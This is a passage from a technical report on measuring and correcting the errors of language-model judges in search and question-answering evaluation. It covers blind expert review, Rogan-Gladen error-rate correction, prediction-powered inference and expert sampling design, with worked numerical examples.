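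The shortcut also changes which systems look good. Kochergin and Konovalov made 258 comparisons of the kind a study of refusals might report, and replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them.

### When the label and the judge answer different questions

Labels can also be accurate and complete but unsuited to the judge's task. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted one false claim in the source passages for each of 275 questions. In one case, they changed the reported rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in 2024 from 48 to 35 per cent. Three language models answered the questions from the altered passages, and then all three judged every answer against the original passages.

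The automatic label recorded whether an answer repeated the planted claim, but the judges had to flag any factual error. The judges raised 209 flags on answers that the label marked as not repeating the claim. One person reviewed 25 of these flags and found no false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained some other error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

One of the 22 questions was about how recent changes at the SEC, the US securities regulator, had affected the reporting of operating leases. The label was correct that the answer did not contain the planted claim. But the answer wrongly attributed to the SEC the effects of a rule from FASB, the body that sets US accounting standards, so the judge was right to flag the answer.

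Even with a random sample, finding zero false alarms in 25 would be compatible with these judges having a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12 per cent. This sample was not random. Ten of the 25 came from answers classed as off-task or unusable, which made up only 25 of all 209 flags. The reviewer also saw the judge's verdict, because the task was to decide whether it was correct.

Some of the "other errors" may also be products of the experiment. An answer that calls the evidence inconsistent can be right about the altered passages it was written from but wrong about the originals, and the review counted such answers as errors. Selvam and Ghosh also reviewed other groups of answers. All 31 answers with neither a planted claim nor a flag had no errors, and six of nine apparent misses were real.

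The same kind of mismatch can arise with relevance labels. In the TREC 2025 track, for example, apparently only the models received the rule about irrelevant material.

### Keeping reviewers blind

Benescu and de Jong suggest that trained annotators should settle the question by comparing the two labels, perhaps with the model's reasoning beside them. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, and their results give reason for caution. Experts and a model judge had each marked the irrelevant paragraphs in long research reports. The team then showed the experts 151 disagreements from 20 reports, with the model's verdict and, where available, its reasons. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective.

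The experts kept their own answer only 15 to 17 per cent of the time. Those who had written the question, on a subject they knew intimately, more often called the difference subjective, while those who were only fairly close to the subject switched to the model's answer more often. The model may have pointed out things they had missed, or they may have been swayed by a confident explanation, and the study's design cannot show which. Experts' agreement with a model's verdict after seeing it therefore does not establish that the model was right. The assessors in the TREC 2024 support task also agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its labels.

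Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a better review in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which compares Jev with GPT-6. They fixed the procedure in advance. At least one model contradicted the label on 163 items in a subset of 990. A team member re-judged all 163, plus 20 items on which both models matched the label, without seeing the original labels or either model's verdict. The table covers the items on which both models contradicted the label.

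| Benchmark | Items | Review sided with the models | Review sided with the label | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: does the evidence support the answer? | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| RewardBench: which answer is better? | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| JudgeBench: which answer is correct? | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

When the models disagreed with the labels, the review found that the labels were usually wrong on HaluEval, but that the models were right only once on JudgeBench. Bad labels in one benchmark are therefore no reason to assume that another has them too. Correcting the HaluEval labels also changed the models' ranking. On 240 answers, Jev was slightly ahead of GPT-6 under the original labels, at 87.5 per cent accuracy against 86.7, but GPT-6 was ahead under the corrected labels, at 98.3 per cent against 95.8.

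This review also has weaknesses, most of which Li and colleagues list. They had planned to use a second human reviewer but used a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, instead, and an author decided the 39 items on which the two reviewers differed. The review also included only 20 items where both models matched the label, too few to estimate how often such labels are wrong. The reviewer confirmed 18 of these labels and could not decide the other two.

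### A fair review, with numbers

A fair review of relevance labels starts with random samples from four groups: passages that both the judge and the expert accepted, that only the judge accepted, that only the expert accepted, and that both rejected. The organiser mixes the samples and removes both sets of labels so that reviewers cannot tell which passages are in dispute. At least two experts then grade every passage independently, using the same definitions and background material as the original expert, and may answer "undecided". Another expert, also blind to the original labels, settles their disagreements. The organiser decides before the review which grades count as relevant and how to treat undecided passages, and afterwards scales each sample up to the size of its group.

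Take the invented judge from the explanation of agreement measures, which labelled 1,000 pairs with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.90. Suppose that the review produces these results, with no passage left undecided:

| Group | Pairs | Reviewed | Relevant in the sample | Relevant in the whole group, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 90 | 45 | 42 | 84 |
| Only the judge accepted | 80 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
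| Only the expert accepted | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Both rejected | 820 | 82 | 2 | 20 |

Half of the judge's apparent false positives were good passages. Someone who reviewed only that group would add 40 correct acceptances to the original 90, giving a precision of 130 / 170 and a recall of 130 / 140. The full review also finds six bad passages that both the judge and the human labellers had accepted, and 20 good ones that both had rejected. After the full review, precision is 124 / 170 and recall is 124 / 150.

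| | Original labels | Only the false positives reviewed | All four groups reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge precision | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Judge recall | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Both reviews show that the judge is much more precise than it first appeared. The judge also misses more relevant passages than the original labels suggested, although the partial review makes its recall look better than it first did.

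The same review can be used to score the original expert. Of the 100 passages the expert accepted, 90 were relevant, a precision of 0.90. But the review identified 150 relevant passages in total, so the expert's recall was only 0.60. The judge finds more relevant passages and the expert wrongly accepts fewer passages, so neither is better in both respects.

The new recall figures are much less certain than the precision figures. The estimate of 20 good passages among those that both the judge and the experts rejected is based on two good passages found in a sample of 82. If the reviewers had found none, the judge's recall would be 0.95, and if they had found five, it would be 0.69. The passages that both rejected are usually the largest group and the dullest to read, but a claim about recall needs a large sample of them.

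## Correcting scores from model labels with a small expert sample

An evaluator who has measured a model judge's errors can also correct the scores based on its labels. Suppose the judge accepts 17 per cent of the 10,000 passages that a search system returned. A few hundred expert labels are enough to estimate the share that experts would accept if they read all 10,000.

### Correcting with error rates

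The correction reverses the formula from the explanation of agreement measures for the share of passages that a judge accepts:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The invented judge from that explanation has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.911. With an observed rate of 17 per cent, the true rate is

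(0.17 + 0.911 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.911 − 1) = 0.081 / 0.811 = 0.10

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for chance in the observed rate and in the estimates of recall and specificity. Before some adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

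[observed × (1 − observed) / N + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + true² × recall × (1 − recall) / m₁] / J²

N is the number of passages the judge labelled, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of irrelevant and relevant passages in the expert sample, and J is recall plus specificity minus 1. Dividing by J² makes the correction unstable when the judge is poor.

Suppose the expert labels 200 random passages and finds 20 relevant. If the judge has the error rates above, the corrected estimate has a 95 per cent interval of 5.0 to 15.0 per cent. The expert's 200 labels alone give an estimate of 10 per cent with a narrower interval, 5.8 to 14.2 per cent, so adding the 10,000 model labels makes the estimate less precise.

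Lee and colleagues calculate that even if half the items are relevant, a judge with equal recall and specificity needs both to exceed about 0.85 before this correction improves on the expert labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met this condition, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark. In the drilling study, GPT-4o with the domain prompt had a J of about 0.48. Correcting its scores this way would give about 3.5 times the variance of counting the expert's labels.

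### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same expert sample more efficiently. It adds the average difference between expert and judge labels to the judge's score:

corrected rate = judge's average over all passages + average of (expert label − judge label) in the sample

If relevant is 1 and irrelevant is 0, the expert label minus the judge's label is −1 for a false positive and +1 for a false negative. In the sample of 200, the judge makes 16 false positives and 2 false negatives, so the average difference is −14 / 200, or −0.07. Adding this to the judge's rate of 0.17 gives a corrected rate of 0.10.

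The 95 per cent interval is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's labels / N)

where n is the size of the expert sample. Here that is 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.0855 / 200 + 0.141 / 10,000), or 5.9 to 14.1 per cent, hardly better than using the expert labels alone.

A later version, PPI++, gives the judge an adjustable weight:

corrected rate = expert's average in the sample + weight × (judge's average over all passages − judge's average in the sample)

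A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The best weight in this example is about 0.5.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 10,000 labels, uncorrected | 17% | 16.3 to 17.7% |
| Expert's 200 labels alone | 10% | 5.8 to 14.2% |
| Error-rate correction | 10% | 5.0 to 15.0% |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 10% | 5.9 to 14.1% |
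| Prediction-powered, weight 0.5 | 10% | 6.8 to 13.2% |

The uncorrected score has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong value. With a weight of 0.5, combining the 200 expert labels with the judge's labels gives an estimate about as precise as one from 340 expert labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives general conditions under which prediction-powered estimates have a smaller variance than error-rate corrections.

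If the judge labels a very large number of passages, n expert labels combined with the model's labels using the best weight give about as precise an estimate as n / (1 − r²) expert labels alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the expert's. The correlation is 0.65 for the invented judge but only about 0.47 for GPT-4o with the domain prompt in the drilling study, where 200 expert labels would be equivalent to roughly 260. A mediocre judge therefore saves little expert work. More model labels don't help much either, since judging a million passages instead of 10,000 in the example would leave the interval almost unchanged.

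### Use in search and question answering

Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) applied the method to search evaluation in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* They calculate a system's score for each query once from the expert's labels and once from the judge's, then average the differences over queries, so the method works for scores such as nDCG as well as for simple proportions.

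Oosterhuis and colleagues tested the prediction-powered intervals on BM25 rankings, with the open model Flan-UL2 as the judge. The intervals contained the true score at least 95 per cent of the time with fewer than 20 labelled queries from the Deep Learning tracks and fewer than 40 from Robust04. Ordinary intervals, which use expert labels alone, needed at least 40 queries from the Deep Learning tracks and about 100 from Robust04. The prediction-powered intervals were more reliable but no narrower, and on the Deep Learning tracks they were wider. Oosterhuis and colleagues also propose a method that shifts the judge's predicted grades up and down until the resulting range contains the true score often enough. This method gave narrower intervals and also works for single queries.

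*ARES*, by Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), applies prediction-powered inference to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It trains small language-model judges on generated questions and corrects their scores with 150 to 300 human-labelled examples. On real systems, the confidence intervals for the relevance of retrieved passages were 7.4 percentage points wide on average and contained the true score more than 95 per cent of the time.

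*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used the method at Amazon to choose between two ways of rewriting shoppers' search queries in India. Experts labelled the top four results for 100 queries in two hours, and Claude 3 Sonnet labelled the top four for another 8,400. The table gives the share of relevant results, shifted by an undisclosed amount for confidentiality.

| Labels | Original queries | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 |
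|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge only, yes/no | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Experts and judge combined | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

Rewrite 2 scored slightly higher on the judge's labels alone, but rewrite 1 scored higher on the combined estimate. In a live test, rewrite 1 raised daily sales by 4.1 per cent and rewrite 2 by 1.7 per cent. This supports the combined estimate, but the expert labels for 100 queries had already given the same order. The table has no uncertainty intervals, and when partial matches counted as relevant, rewrite 2 was ahead by 0.1 points on the combined estimate.

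The gain in precision is also uncertain. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports that adding Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries to 30 expert-labelled ones reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Achieving that reduction with expert labels alone would take nearly 50 queries. But another table in the full paper gives a standard error of 4.45 for apparently the same combination, which would mean no improvement.

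### The InsightRAG audit

*InsightRAG* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates precision and recall from an expert sample. Its system writes survey articles and finds papers by following citations from a starting paper. On ten computer-science topics, it retrieved 1,879 papers, including 41 per cent of the 248 on comparison lists taken from human-written surveys. About 95 per cent of the retrieved papers were therefore not on the lists, but a language model judged 95 per cent of all the retrieved papers relevant.

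To check the papers outside the lists, Lin and colleagues sampled ten for each topic and had two PhD students judge them against the topic's definition. The students judged 90 of the 100 valid, with a 95 per cent interval of 82.6 to 94.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues then applied this 90 per cent rate to all the papers outside the lists and projected a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.90.

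The 90 per cent precision figure depends on the unsampled papers being relevant as often as the sampled ones. The sample included ten papers from every topic, however many InsightRAG had retrieved. The average was 188 papers per topic, but reruns from the original starting papers returned only 34 for one topic and 69 for another. If the larger topics contain a larger share of irrelevant papers, 90 per cent is too high. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the two students, and the paper does not report how well they agreed with each other.

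The recall figure depends on a much stronger assumption, that every relevant paper is either on a human list or among those InsightRAG found. The calculation leaves out relevant papers that both missed. InsightRAG found most of the papers in this pool, so its recall is bound to look high. The human lists are a more independent check, and InsightRAG found only 41 per cent of the papers on them. Unless the listed papers were unusually hard to find, its true recall is probably much closer to 0.41 than to 0.89.

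The projection is also hard to reproduce because Lin and colleagues describe it only in words. The published totals give a precision of about 0.905 and a recall of about 0.92. The small differences from the reported values matter far less than the assumption about missing papers.

A second audit in the same paper has model and human labels for the same items, which prediction-powered inference requires. A language model checked 84 claims from surveys by six systems and found that the cited paper at least partly supported 51 of them, or 61 per cent. People checked 24 of these claims and accepted 13. The model had accepted the same 13 and four more, so its rate on this sample was 4/24, or 17 percentage points, higher than the human rate. Subtracting this difference from 61 per cent gives a corrected share of 44 per cent. This is lower than the 54 per cent that people accepted in the sample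 because the model accepted 71 per cent of those 24 claims but only 61 per cent of all 84, which suggests that the sample was easier than average. With so few claims, the interval runs from about 26 to 63 per cent.

### When correction fails

Lee and colleagues show that error-rate correction lets evaluators reuse one labelled sample for every system they compare, if only the share of relevant items changes between systems. Suppose 20 per cent of the passages a second search system returns are relevant, and the hypothetical judge accepts 25 per cent. Correcting with the recall and specificity measured on the first system still gives the correct 20 per cent. Prediction-powered inference with the first system's sample would subtract 7 points and give 18 per cent.

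Reuse fails when the systems return different kinds of irrelevant passage. In the next example, half of each system's passages are relevant, but system B returns many more topical near misses than system A. The judge accepts every relevant passage, 40 per cent of near misses and 2 per cent of unrelated passages.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 50% | 50% |
| Topical near misses | 10% | 45% |
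| Unrelated | 40% | 5% |
| Accepted by the judge | 55% | 68% |
| Error-rate correction, pooled sample | 41% | 59% |
| Prediction-powered inference, pooled sample | 43% | 57% |
| Either correction, separate samples | 50% | 50% |

The judge's true specificity is 0.90 on system A and 0.64 on system B, so a sample drawn equally from both gives an estimate of 0.77. Correcting both systems' scores with this pooled estimate gets their average right but widens the false gap between them from 13 to 17 points. A larger pooled sample would narrow the confidence intervals without removing this error.

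Oosterhuis and colleagues collected labels that can be used to check this problem on real data. They scored rankings by DCG, which is nDCG without the final division. On the Deep Learning tracks, the judge's labels raised BM25's score from 8.25 to 12.93, an excess of 4.68, and the score of a ranker based on a language model from 12.81 to 23.73, an excess of 10.92. The paper does not propose subtracting BM25's excess from the second ranker's score, but doing so would leave 19.05, which is still 6.24 too high and slightly above the 19.00 of a perfect ranking.

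*ARES* uses one human-labelled set for all the systems it compares. With the basic formula, this adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change the ranking. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that prediction-powered inference improved the ranking, but they don't explain how. Their main test could not have revealed the problem with near misses, because the judge's specificity was probably much the same for every system. They built nine artificial systems with 70 to 90 per cent relevant passages and drew the irrelevant ones for all nine from the same sources, either the same document as the relevant passage or a random one.

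*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a shared correction failing on answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was far worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
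| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate samples | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse, and the interval excluded any lead for Gemma. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference gave the correct direction for the difference, but its interval also missed the true value.

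Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, both with intervals. A clear difference is a strong reason not to share a sample between systems, but sharing may still be unsafe without one. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting both models with a shared sample put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically level.

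### Drawing the expert sample

The safest design is a separate random sample from each system's results. In the two-system example, 200 expert labels and 10,000 model labels per system would give prediction-powered intervals of about ±3 points for system A and ±5 for system B. The interval for the difference between the systems would be about ±6 points, compared with ±10 from the expert labels alone. Halving the ±6 interval would take roughly four times as many expert labels. If both systems answered the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a narrower interval, because hard questions lower both scores.

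All the passage intervals above treat labels as independent, but labels for passages returned for the same question rarely are. Suppose the 200 labels come from 20 questions with ten passages each. If the errors within a question have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and an interval of ±3.2 points becomes ±4.4. It is therefore better to spread a fixed number of labels over more questions. A measure such as nDCG@10 limits how far they can be spread, because it needs labels for all ten results of each sampled question. The sample size is then the number of questions, so 30 questions with ten labelled passages each count as 30 observations rather than 300.

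Sampling by the judge's decision can save more work. In the example with 10 per cent relevant passages, the evaluator could draw 100 passages that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected. Multiplying each group's share of relevant passages by the group's size, and adding the results, gives the true rate:

0.17 × 0.529 + 0.83 × 0.012 = 0.10

The interval would be about ±2.5 points, compared with ±3.2 for the best prediction-powered estimate from a simple random sample. Accepted passages are a small group in which the judge is often wrong, so extra labels there narrow the interval more. But the 100 rejected passages would contain only about one relevant passage on average, so the interval is rough. A study that also needs the judge's recall should sample more rejected passages.

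The experts should also record whether each irrelevant passage is a near miss or unrelated. The evaluator can then pool these passages across systems to measure how often the judge accepts each type, provided that rate is the same in every system. A sample from each system gives that system's proportion of near misses. In system B, 45 of every 50 irrelevant passages are near misses, so the judge's specificity is (45 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.98) / 50 = 0.638. With this value, the error-rate formula corrects the judge's 68 per cent to 50 per cent. A passage's type is unknown until an expert reads it, but the evaluator can find enough near misses by drawing extra passages from groups likely to contain them, such as highly ranked results or those the judge graded 1 or 2. The calculation must then weight each passage to undo the extra sampling.

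The evaluator should fix these rules before labelling starts. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on this kind of evaluation assumes that earlier results do not influence which items people label next. An evaluator who keeps adding labels until one system appears to win needs methods designed for that way of stopping.

A sample also goes out of date. Divekar warns that the correction may deteriorate if the queries change over time. It can also deteriorate if a new version of the search engine returns more near misses, in which case the evaluator needs experts to label results from the new version.
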